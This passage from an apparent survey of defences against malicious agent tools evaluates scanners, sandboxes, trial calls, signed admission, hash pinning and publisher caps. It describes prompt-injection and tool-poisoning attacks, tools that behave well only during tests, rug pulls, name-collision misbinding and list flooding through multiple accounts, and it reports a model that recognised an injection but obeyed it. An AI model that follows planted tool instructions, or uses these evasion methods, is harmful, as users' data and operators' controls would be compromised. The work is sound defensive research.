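*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tests detectors on agent skills from sources absent from the training data. A classifier based on word frequencies, similar to one of Mattsson and colleagues' models, caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of honest ones. Three ready-made scanners did no better overall. Cisco's caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of honest ones, SkillSpector caught none and flagged 0.6%, and SkillFortify caught 25.3% and flagged 49.9%. Skills may be harder to screen than tool descriptions because they consist largely of instructions, but a classifier for an open registry will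 also face publishers it wasn't trained on.

Making a detector more sensitive also tends to produce more false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared two configurations of one detector on 1,116 tool-poisoning examples. The first caught 59.9% and the second 96.9%, but false alarms rose from 92 to 178. Some of the alarms counted as false were correct. For example, one record labelled honest was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. Labelling errors like this can make a detector look worse than it is.

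The timing of a check matters as well as its accuracy. Mattsson and colleagues run their classifier on the tool the model has already selected, just before the call. That is too late to stop cross-tool poisoning, which the MCPTox attacks use, because the selected tool in those attacks is legitimate.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when hostile tools are rare. Let $p$ be the share of tools that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged tool is hostile is then

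$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner has a 44.4% detection rate and a 7.2% false-alarm rate. If these rates apply to single descriptions and 1% of a library of 10,000 tools is malicious, the scanner would flag about 44 of the 100 malicious tools and 713 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only about 6% of the flagged tools would be malicious, and 56 malicious tools would pass. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

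Other checks give the following results at the same 1%. The studies counted different things, so the comparison is only rough.

| Check | What the study counted | Detection | False alarms | Flagged per 10,000 | Share of flagged that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli, all three checks | Scenarios | 44.4% | 7.2% | 757 | 5.9% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli, instruction patterns only | Scenarios | 44.4% | 4.8% | 520 | 8.5% |
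| Cisco's offline rules | Sessions | 15.9% | 16.3% | 1,630 | 1.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Skills | 95.6% | 62.4% | 6,273 | 1.5% |

The 1% share of hostile tools is an assumption, and the real share varies between libraries. If 10% of tools were hostile, about 41% of the scanner's flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 125 honest descriptions. The result is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 13%, so if 1% of tools were hostile, between 3% and 10% of flagged tools would be hostile.

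False alarms also affect ordinary tasks. If each honest tool has a 7.2% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, 31% of candidate lists with five honest tools will contain at least one flagged tool. Removing flagged tools automatically would often take away a useful one, unless the retriever had supplied a good replacement. Holding calls to flagged tools for review interrupts fewer tasks, since the agent never calls most of the tools in a list. But it doesn't protect against cross-tool poisoning, because the malicious description stays in the prompt.

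### Training the selector to resist

A developer can train the selector to ignore instructions hidden in tool descriptions instead of filtering the descriptions. StruQ splits the model's input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt. SecAlign shows the model injected text along with a safe and an unsafe response, and trains it to prefer the safe one.

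Neither StruQ nor SecAlign stopped ToolHijacker. With StruQ, the fluent version of Shi and colleagues' attack still got its tool chosen in 99.71% of MetaTool trials and 92.71% of ToolBench trials. With SecAlign, it succeeded in 96.71% and 90.43%. A selector has to use the descriptions to choose a tool, even if it treats them as untrusted data. It can therefore follow none of the instructions in them and still choose a tool because its description falsely claims it is the best.

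Jia and colleagues got a very different result with their own attack. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and also measured how well each version used legitimate tools without an attack. The last column gives the range across three kinds of private information the attack targeted.

| Model | Correct tool chosen, no attack | Quality of arguments, out of 10 | Hostile tool chosen |
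|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18% | 3.55 | 34–67% |
| StruQ | 15% | 2.83 | 6–9% |
| SecAlign | 17% | 2.57 | 6–10% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a later version | 17% | 3.30 | 33–68% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign resist the attack mainly because the training made the models worse at using tools. The lower quality of the tool-call arguments supports this, but the selection figures fit less well. Correct choices fell by at most three percentage points, while hostile choices fell by about three quarters or more. The undefended model also chose tools poorly and had little room to get worse, so the test can't show how much the same training would harm a model that chooses well.

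The two studies' results may differ partly because of their prompts. ToolHijacker's prompt requires the model to select exactly one tool, whereas the agent in Jia and colleagues' study could decline to call any. A model that has become less likely to use tools would look safer only in their study.

Newer models differ widely in their resistance to explicit instructions. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker's goal, or if the attacker's server received a request. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still followed it.

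For attacks of this kind, the choice of model can matter more than a scanner. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 would cut the attacks' success rate by almost nine tenths, while the scanner rejected fewer than half of the scenarios. However, the scenarios were based on published techniques that some models may have seen in training, and the study didn't measure how well the models completed tasks without an attack. A model that resists explicit orders may also still be open to persuasion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose the hostile tool in 22 of 100 trials when Jia and colleagues tested their attack on it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

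## Testing what a tool does against what it says

Text scanners can't catch a tool like the hostile Gmail one, because its description is accurate and the harm is all in the code. An operator has to read the code or run the tool to catch it.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how well descriptions alone can identify malicious tools. They took eight benign MCP tools and eight malicious variants of real tools, leaving the variants' descriptions unchanged. Their rules for checking descriptions rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the benign ones, which is no better than chance.

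### Mismatches in honest tools

Rejecting every tool whose description differs from its code would also reject many legitimate tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found that 775 of them (35%) had at least one tool with a mismatch. Many of these mismatches are probably due to careless documentation. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers, found 3,449 cases in which the explanation of a parameter didn't fit the code or the declared format, and attributed them to developers who treat documentation as an afterthought.

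If 1% of servers were hostile and all the hostile ones had a mismatch, only about one in 35 mismatched servers would be hostile, so the type of mismatch matters. An incorrectly described parameter is weak evidence of an attack, while a connection to an address the tool has no reason to contact is much stronger evidence.

### How well code detectors work

Code detectors look for harmful behaviour directly, without comparing it with a tool's description. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on 5,727 real tools to which they had added malicious code, and on 1,147 code repositories of benign tools. Of the six, VirusTotal passes files to many antivirus engines, and Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three use language models and were built for agent tools. The table averages the results over 13 kinds of malicious behaviour and 11 categories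 of repository.

| Detector | Malicious tools caught | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0.3% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 37% | 38% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 37% | 0.6% |
| Bandit | 86% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 92% | 66% |

The Tencent and Ant Group detectors flagged honest code about as often as malicious code. Combining all six detectors gave an accuracy of 81.4% across all the test sets, which included another 1,300 tools that were all malicious. However, 86% of the samples were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have been 86% accurate. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the honest tools that the combination had flagged and found no malicious behaviour.

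Cisco's scanner has the most useful balance. If 1% of tools were hostile and these rates held, about 38% of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for any of the text checks in the previous section. It caught at least 80% of the tools that stole data by copying it to a file or sending it out. But it missed 90% of those that searched for login details and all of those that planted false records in the agent's memory.

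### Running the tool in a sandbox

Most of these detectors use static analysis, which examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what happens. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit that does both. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns linked to abilities such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic part starts the server in a container and sends its tools hostile inputs, such as shell commands, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records commands, file operations and network connections.

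In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, static analysis flagged both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript ones because the analyser can't parse JavaScript. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine, since the kernel monitor works the same way for any language. The gap is therefore mostly due to missing language support, which a better static analyser could add.

The nine-out-of-nine result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't measure how often the dynamic analysis raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers, each with a different flaw, received the same risk score of 60.7, so the monitor may have been detecting something that JavaScript servers have in common, such as the way they start.

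Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, monitor only the network traffic while a tool runs. A proxy decrypts the traffic and converts it into a list of events, and a small language model trained for the task labels the list as benign or as a type of attack. The team tested it on 984 tools from 109 real servers, with and without inserted attack code. They report the $F_1$ score, which depends on the attacks caught ($TP$), the false alarms ($FP$) and the attacks missed ($FN$):

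$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

ShieldNet scored 0.998 and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tools, while three static scanners scored between 0.029 and 0.172. A tool can return a normal answer while its code attacks something else, and GPT-5.2 scored only 0.027 when given each tool's inputs and outputs but not the network traffic.

The $F_1$ score overstates how well detectors perform here because attacks far outnumbered benign runs. A detector that flagged every run scored 0.974. The false-alarm rate is a better guide. If 1% of tools were malicious, about 31% of ShieldNet's alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

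The test setup may also have made detection easier. The researchers had the inserted code send an extra network signal, such as a ping, to confirm that each attack had run. One attack trace in the paper contains pings, so the model may have learned partly from a signal that real attackers wouldn't send.

ShieldNet's monitoring added 21% to the running time. Without decryption, it flagged 89.6% of benign tools, so an operator has to decrypt everything the tools send. ShieldNet also can't detect purely local damage, such as deleted files.

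### Writing the description from the code

The authors of these detectors all try to identify bad tools. *TRUSTDESC* instead discards the publisher's description and generates a new one in three steps:

1. A component called SliceMin finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and collects the code that this function can reach. A language model then removes branches that this particular tool never uses.
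2. DescGen has a language model write a summary, a list of functions and an input format from the remaining code. An attacker could hide a sales pitch in the code itself, so DescGen first deletes comments, cuts variable and function names to 20 characters and strips promotional words from them.
3. DynVer turns each testable claim into a task, has an agent carry it out and asks a language model whether the result supports the claim. It removes claims that fail.

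The third step catches mistakes by the model that wrote the description. In its first draft for one spreadsheet tool, the model wrote that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. A test call without the sign produced an error, so DynVer corrected the description.

The team generated descriptions for 52 tools from 12 MCP servers and gave an agent 208 tasks. The agent completed 84.1% with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Half the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have given those descriptions an advantage, but replacing the originals did not appear to make the tools less useful in this test. Generating a description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it cost about eight times as much and took 52 seconds.

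More accurate descriptions can also reduce operational risk. The same spreadsheet tool blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its original description omitted this restriction. When the agent tried one of those formulas, it got an error and then wrote the formula with a second tool that had no such check. The new description included the restriction, so the model could reject the request without calling either tool.

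The results against attacks are good but narrow. The researchers tested seven published tools with manipulative descriptions, and none of the planted instructions or misleading terms appeared in the new descriptions. They compared only the texts and didn't run the attacks. In another test, a language model played an attacker that could change only the names of functions and variables. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool over the original between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The rate showed no upward trend, but a real attacker could publish the version that did best.

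The new descriptions were less effective at steering the agent away from poorly protected tools. When the team offered the agent both a tool and a copy with its security checks removed, the agent still chose the copy 41.6% of the time.

*TRUSTDESC* assumes that the code isn't malicious and leaves hostile code to malware scanners. That is a large assumption given Hu and colleagues' results. A faithful description of the hostile Gmail tool would mention the second recipient, and the selector or a human reviewer might then reject it, but *TRUSTDESC* doesn't test tools of this kind. The method mainly protects against false tool descriptions and planted instructions.

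### Trial calls, limits and a running record

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, a different group from the SEAL team, check a server before, during and after use. Before the agent uses it, a language model invents calls that fit each tool's declared inputs but contain no real user data, four per tool by default. The system sends these to the server, and a language model judges whether each result is malicious or inconsistent with the description. For $N$ trial calls,

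$$S_{\text{deny}} = \frac{\text{number of results judged bad}}{N},$$

and the system rejects the server if this share exceeds 0.5.

Pooling the results like this can hide one bad tool among many good ones. If one of a server's ten tools fails all four of its trials and the others pass all of theirs, the score is only 4/40, or 0.1. Detection then depends on a second step, in which the model reviews all the descriptions and results together.

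During a real call, the tool runs in a sandbox that permits access only to certain files and network addresses. The system blocks anything outside those limits and uses a language model to judge whether the permitted actions look suspicious. After five calls, it has a baseline of behaviour. Every three calls, it compares recent behaviour with that baseline and rates the change from 1 to 5, and it can reject the server if the rating is high.

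The test used 76 malicious servers and six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 10.05% of the servers failed to cause harm without protection, compared with 95.30% with MCPShield.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on the model. On average, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 2.35% of honest servers, DeepSeek V3.2 rejected 18.82% and Qwen3-235B rejected 29.41%. Most of the reported rates are consistent with a sample of 17 honest servers, so they are rough estimates. An operator choosing a model for this job would need to test it on honest tools as well as hostile ones.

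A sandbox that only limits which network addresses a tool can reach might miss the hostile Gmail tool, because the tool could send its extra copy through Gmail's servers, which it legitimately needs to reach. A test with an imitation email service would show the second recipient.

### Tools that behave well only during tests

A hostile tool can behave harmlessly during testing and attack afterwards. MCPShield makes this easy because it marks its trial calls as trials, and a server could check for the marker. Zhou and colleagues' tests included ten servers that carried out covert file operations and network connections only outside trial calls. The trial stage caught between 38% and 100% of them, depending on the model, and the sandbox caught the rest. The servers also returned text meant to influence the judging model, which may have made some of them easier to detect at the trial stage.

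Even without a marker, a few trial calls can easily miss a rare trigger. If a tool misbehaves on a share $p$ of inputs and the tester tries $m$ of them at random, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is

$$(1-p)^m.$$

If each trial call has a 1% chance ($p = 0.01$) of triggering the behaviour, four calls will miss it 96% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires 299 calls. An attacker can evade any number of such tests by making the trigger depend on a date or a particular user. Static analysis, by contrast, can find code that no test call runs.

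Zhou and colleagues also tested servers that behaved properly at first and switched to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. MCPShield stopped 79% to 98% of these attacks, depending on the model. The trial stage stopped 2% with one model and 55% with another, the sandbox stopped 35% to 58%, and the periodic comparison stopped 1% to 27%. The trial-stage rejections are hard to interpret because the servers hadn't yet started to misbehave.

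The periodic comparison can come too late to stop a single damaging call. With a check every three calls, a tool that turns hostile can run up to three times before the system compares its behaviour with the baseline. Only the sandbox can prevent the first harmful call, and only if the call does something the sandbox forbids or its model flags as suspicious.

### Turning evidence into a decision

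Ravindran and Deochake separate collecting evidence from deciding what to do with it. Their system, ToolGuardian, collects four kinds of evidence, each harder to obtain than the last, and converts them into simple facts, such as "this tool reads database records" or "this tool makes an undeclared network connection."

It then applies policies written in answer set programming, a way of stating rules as logical conditions over recorded facts. A program called a solver works out which conclusions follow, so the same facts always give the same decision and a reviewer can trace it to a particular rule. One sample rule is:

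```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

It denies any tool that can both run shell commands and access the network. The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and".

The next table gives the results for the 16 tools as the researchers added evidence.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Honest tools rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.56 |
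| + record of operating-system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.77 |
| + effects seen in trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.86 |
| + analysis of the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.82 |

Checking records of real behaviour cleared the honest tools that the description-based rules had rejected. Checking source code caught one more malicious tool, but it also led the rules to reject two honest tools with powerful functions. One of these could control a computer's terminal, run programs and capture the screen, so its abilities resembled those of an attack tool.

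ToolGuardian can also admit a tool with restrictions, and it never admitted an honest tool without them, a drawback that the zeros in the table don't show. With evidence from trial runs, it attached a restriction or a warning to all eight honest tools and to the two malicious ones it didn't reject. In practice, the system's safety depends on how well those restrictions work.

The choice of rule engine mattered less than the evidence. With trial-run evidence, ordinary program code and a language model applying the same policy both scored 0.86. The test is too small to separate close results, since six and seven rejections differ by only one tool.

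The facts remain useful after a tool is admitted because they can show that two acceptable tools are dangerous together. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to read database records and to update a GitHub project, but ToolGuardian blocks the update if it follows the read, because private records could leave the company. ToolGuardian decided all 20 test scenarios of this general kind correctly, including 12 with a single call. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as the researchers intended.

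### What to test in advance and what to check for each task

Most of this work is too slow to repeat for every user request. Generating five descriptions in sequence with Gemini 3 Flash would take more than two minutes, and MCPShield's trial calls use roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as normal use of the server. An operator can do both once, when a tool enters the library, as with text screening. Generating new descriptions for a library of 10,000 tools would cost about $130 and take 71 hours in sequence, or much less in parallel.

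| Check | When it fits | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Code detectors | Admission | When the code or the detector changes |
| *TRUSTDESC* | Admission, before the retriever indexes the tool | When the code changes |
| MCPShield's trial calls | Admission | When the server changes |
| ToolGuardian's rules | Admission, and again before a call | When the facts or the task change |
| Sandbox and network monitoring | While the tool runs | Every call |

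Between retrieval and execution, the verification layer then only has to confirm that each candidate's stored result applies to the current version, and remove or restrict the tool accordingly. ToolGuardian's solver is also fast enough to run at this point because it works from facts the operator has already collected. If the retriever returns a tool that nobody has tested, the safest quick response is to leave it out or hold the call, and test it later.

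Replacing descriptions at admission would also stop publishers from getting tools into the candidate list simply by writing descriptions to match popular requests, because the retriever would rank tools by the new text. The *TRUSTDESC* tests didn't include a retriever, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Stored results are valid only for the code the operator tested. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool's code or behaviour has stayed the same since approval. An operator can fix the version and compare a hash of the package before each use, or accept only packages that a trusted party has signed. But a server can load code from elsewhere while it runs, which changes its behaviour without changing the package. The operator would have to block such downloads or keep the tool in a sandbox.

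### Remote tools

Many of these methods don't work for tools that run remotely, on the publisher's own computers, and about half the servers in the official registry are available only this way. An operator usually can't read a remote tool's code, record its operating-system calls or put it in a sandbox. *TRUSTDESC* excludes remote tools, and its team dropped eight of the 20 servers in the initial sample because they were remote or required paid accounts. Zhou and colleagues likewise designed MCPShield for servers that the operator runs.

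Trial calls are still possible, and they can reveal problems that don't show up in source code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) ran dynamic tests on 414 live servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's public advisory system. According to the paper, source code doesn't show how a publisher has configured a running server or whether its access controls work. The server may also be running different code from what the publisher posted.

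Trial calls can't show what a remote server does with the data it receives. If the hostile Gmail tool ran on the attacker's computer, it could send the user's message correctly, keep a copy and return the expected confirmation. The reply and the traffic on the user's side would be the same as a legitimate tool's. The operator can withhold sensitive data from a remote tool, but otherwise has to decide whether to trust its publisher.

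## Using publisher identity, reputation and variety to control the list

Trusting a tool because of its publisher works only if the agent knows whose tool it is about to run. MCP doesn't guarantee this. A server must give each of its own tools a different name, but tools on two servers can have the same name, and the protocol doesn't require an identifier that ties a tool to a verified publisher.

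### Requests that go to the wrong provider

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) call the resulting failure tool-provider misbinding. The user wants one provider's tool, but the agent runs another's. The attacker only needs to run a server that the agent also connects to.

The team connected five models to an honest server and an attacker's server. The honest server offered a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it. The attacker's server offered one tool, and the team varied its name, description and parameters in 12 combinations. The team tested each model on each combination 50 times, using ten wordings of the same request. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's tool and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it asked the user to clarify. "Compatible" parameters accept the same inputs as the honest tool's.

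| What the attacker's tool had | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 2% | 0% (2%) | 0% (20%) | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% (22%) | 0% (46%) | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, compatible parameters | 12% | 0% (22%) | 60% (22%) | 40% | 28% |
| Same name and description, compatible parameters | 100% | 6% (94%) | 84% (16%) | 100% | 100% |
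| Different name, "official"-sounding description, compatible parameters | 4% | 0% (22%) | 42% (56%) | 20% | 50% |

Copying only the name was almost harmless. Compatible parameters made the largest difference, raising the attack's average success rate from 0% to 78% when the attacker had already copied the name and description. Three models chose the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the ten wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

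The 100% figures may depend on the setup. The two tools looked nearly the same in that test, so a model choosing at random would have picked the attacker's about half the time. Something other than chance, possibly the order of the list, must have influenced the choice, and the study didn't vary the order.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user instead of guessing. This prevents silent mistakes, but the user can answer correctly only if the agent shows which server each tool comes from.

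Refusing duplicate names helps somewhat. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded in 16.6% of trials with Pydantic AI, the framework that does this, compared with 23% to 26% for nine others. But the last row of the table shows that an attacker can also succeed with a different name, and names that differ only slightly are already common. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names matched except for an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Many of these packages are presumably legitimate, so a similar name is weak evidence of fraud, but it also does little to help the user find the original.

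Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, treats name collisions as a mistake in how agents merge the tool lists of several servers. Iyer proposes resolving every call to a server-tool pair and rejecting any call that matches no known pair. The pair identifies which server will run the call, but if two servers offer a tool called data_fetch_and_store, both pairs are valid and the check can't determine which server the user meant.

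Anbiaee and colleagues propose, but did not test, binding each tool to a verified provider. A publisher would sign a list of its tools, and each tool would have a permanent identifier that includes the provider. The agent's software would compare hashes of the parameters and refuse anything that didn't match.

### Admitting servers with a signed document

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an MCP extension with some of these features, built for the agent platform Enclawed. A server publishes a short document at a fixed web address, giving its identity, publisher, version and clearance (the most sensitive level of data it may handle). The document carries a digital signature that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

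The operator keeps a trust root, a list of the public keys it accepts and the clearance levels that each key's owner may vouch for. In the strict version of the system, the software locks this list at startup, so an attacker can't add a key while the agent is running. Before it admits a server, the software makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
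2. It has a signature and names the key that made it.
3. That key is in the trust root and has not expired.
4. The key's owner may vouch for the clearance level in the document.
5. The signature matches the document's contents.
6. The clearance is at least as high as the task requires.
7. If the document lists web hosts, the server is at one of them.

The fourth check prevents a publisher with a valid key from giving itself a higher clearance. The seventh check, which Metere added after adversarial tests exposed the gap in an earlier version, prevents an attacker from copying a genuine document to another address.

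For each admitted server, the operator writes a closed list of allowed tools. The software refuses any other tool, even if the server offers it and the model calls it. Before every call, the software checks this list and repeats the server check, so one successful connection doesn't give permanent access. For Google's Gmail server, the list includes tools for searching messages and creating drafts but not for deleting everything. The closed list therefore reduces operational risk as well as the risk from hostile tools.

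In the strict version, a failed server check blocks the connection. The open version only warns, although the closed tool list still applies. Both keep a tamper-evident log.

To test the system, Metere had a small language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the closed list and 14,378 forged documents. The software rejected all of them. This was predictable because the list accepts only exact names and the model had no private key. The test shows that the software follows its rules but doesn't establish that those rules are sufficient.

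Public MCP servers don't yet publish these documents, including Google's Gmail server, which prompted the project. For that server, the platform relies on a configuration file signed by a key it already trusts. The closed list controls which tools can run but not which descriptions the model receives, so cross-tool poisoning remains possible unless the operator also removes forbidden tools from the candidate list. Metere states that the system does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its allowed tools, or detect changes to those tools after admission.

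### Pinning a tool's definition

A publisher can get a harmless tool approved and change it later, which researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The tool keeps its old name and version number, so the agent's software never prompts the user to approve it again.

Hash pinning detects changes to the definition. A hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different result. When the operator approves a tool, the software stores

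$$h_0 = H(\text{name},\ \text{description},\ \text{parameters}).$$

The software recomputes the hash each time the server sends its tool list. If the result differs from $h_0$, the software blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. Unlike a hash of the code, this check also works for remote tools, because every server has to send its tool definitions to the agent.

Agent software rarely compares a tool's description with an earlier one, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 12 frameworks they examined does. The frameworks request the tool list at most once per session, so the stored hash must be kept between sessions to be useful. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, who replied that the program running the agent should protect against it by reviewing tool calls.

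The official registry can't supply the reference copy either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions, so an operator has to collect the definitions from the servers.

The main drawback of pinning is that legitimate tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial sample and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) counted the approvals that different rules would have required over 604 releases of 39 MCP servers.

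| When the software asks again | Repeat approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the parameters | 1,197 |
| The parameters allow something new | 645 |
| The change could break old calls | 617 |

Pinning the whole definition would have produced about eight approval requests per update for third-party servers, compared with about one every three updates for the official reference servers. A user who faces eight requests at a time may well approve them without reading them.

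The third rule in the table is Ameur and colleagues' own. It would have caught a change to Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer. One release added a parameter for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. The fourth rule would have accepted this change because every old call still worked. But a safety rule written for one shell may not work in another.

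The third rule leads to fewer requests, but it ignores changes to the description, so it would miss an instruction added for cross-tool poisoning. An operator who uses it would need to screen each changed description separately.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and found that checking only the tools that have changed most in the past misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also rechecking the whole library at regular intervals.

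### Why a valid signature doesn't make a tool harmless

A signature shows who published a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the software does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a validly signed tool that did its advertised job while leaking confidential data. Checking the signature and pinning the publisher's key did not prevent the leak. A signature is valid even if the publisher is dishonest or has unknowingly included someone else's malicious code.

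Hash pinning has a similar limit, because a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a database server. One version allowed a call to change data even in read-only mode, and a later version refused the same call. The later version was safer, but an operator who went back to the older one would restore the problem, and comparing definitions would not reveal it. Version numbers can miss such changes too. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted, although no server's reported version changed. Detecting these changes requires testing what the tool does.

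### Six defences against a flooded list

A publisher's identity also helps judge the candidate list as a whole. ToolFlood, the attack that fills every place in the list with planted tools, works best when one publisher can take any number of places. Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against 100 planted tools on ToolBench, with five tools per list and GPT-4o as the selector. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o chose a planted tool.

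| Defence | What it does | Attack succeeded | Whole list planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt-injection filter | Removes descriptions that contain hidden instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval | Also scores shared words, not only meaning | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Duplicate removal | Drops tools that are more than 0.92 similar to a higher-ranked one | 83.6% | 74.6% |
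| Variety ranking | Prefers tools unlike those already in the list | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Reputation ranking | Adds the publisher's reputation to the score | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| Publisher cap | Allows at most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

Meta's Prompt Guard filter made no difference because the planted descriptions contain no instructions, only ordinary descriptions that match the task well. Removing duplicates did little because the attacker selects planted tools that cover different versions of the request.

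Variety ranking, known as maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one tool at a time. From the 50 most relevant tools, it repeatedly adds the tool $t$ with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\mathrm{Sim}(q,t) - 0.5\max_{u \in L}\mathrm{Sim}(t,u),$$

where $q$ is the task and $L$ contains the tools already in the list. The second term penalises a tool for resembling any of them. It has no effect on the first choice, because the list is still empty, so the most relevant tool always takes first place. During an attack, that is usually a planted tool. For a request to schedule language lessons, variety ranking replaced only one of the five planted tools with an honest one, and a planted tool stayed at the top.

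The defence more than halved the share of lists made up entirely of planted tools, but it reduced the attack's success rate by only about ten percentage points, because a planted tool often still looks like the best match even when the selector could choose an honest one.

### Limiting each publisher's share

The publisher cap worked best. All the planted tools came from one account, so the cap limited the attacker to at most two of the five places on the list. The measured success rate was 41.4%, close to the 40% expected if nearly every list still contained two planted tools and GPT-4o picked at random. The cap reduced the attacker's share of the list, but there is no sign that GPT-4o became better at avoiding the planted tools that remained.

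An attacker with several accounts can get around the cap. To fill a list of $k$ places with a cap of $c$ tools per publisher, the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{c} \right\rceil$$

accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up. For five places and a cap of two, that is three accounts. Lowering the cap to one raises the number only to five. Jawad and Brunel point out that publishing in open catalogues usually requires no more than a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain. A cap is a serious obstacle only if publisher identities are hard to obtain, for example because the operator adds each publisher to a trust root.

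Caps can also do harm when one trusted publisher supplies most of a library's tools. In the bank example, all six tools come from the bank. A cap of two would admit pay_balance and balance_lookup, then leave the third place empty or give it to an outside publisher. The bank should exempt its own tools, but an attacker who takes over an exempt account can then flood the list.

### What reputation can outweigh

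Jawad and Brunel's reputation ranking gives each tool the score

$$0.7 \times \text{similarity} + 0.3 \times \text{reputation}.$$

They set the reputation of honest publishers to 1 and that of the attacker to 0.3. Let $s_h$ be the hostile tool's similarity to the task and $s_g$ the honest tool's. The hostile tool ranks higher when

$$0.7\,s_h + 0.3 \times 0.3 > 0.7\,s_g + 0.3 \times 1,$$

which simplifies to

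$$s_h - s_g > \frac{0.21}{0.7} = 0.30.$$

The hostile tool therefore needs a similarity lead of more than 0.30. If the honest tool has a similarity of 0.60, its score is 0.72, and the hostile tool needs a similarity above 0.90 to beat it.

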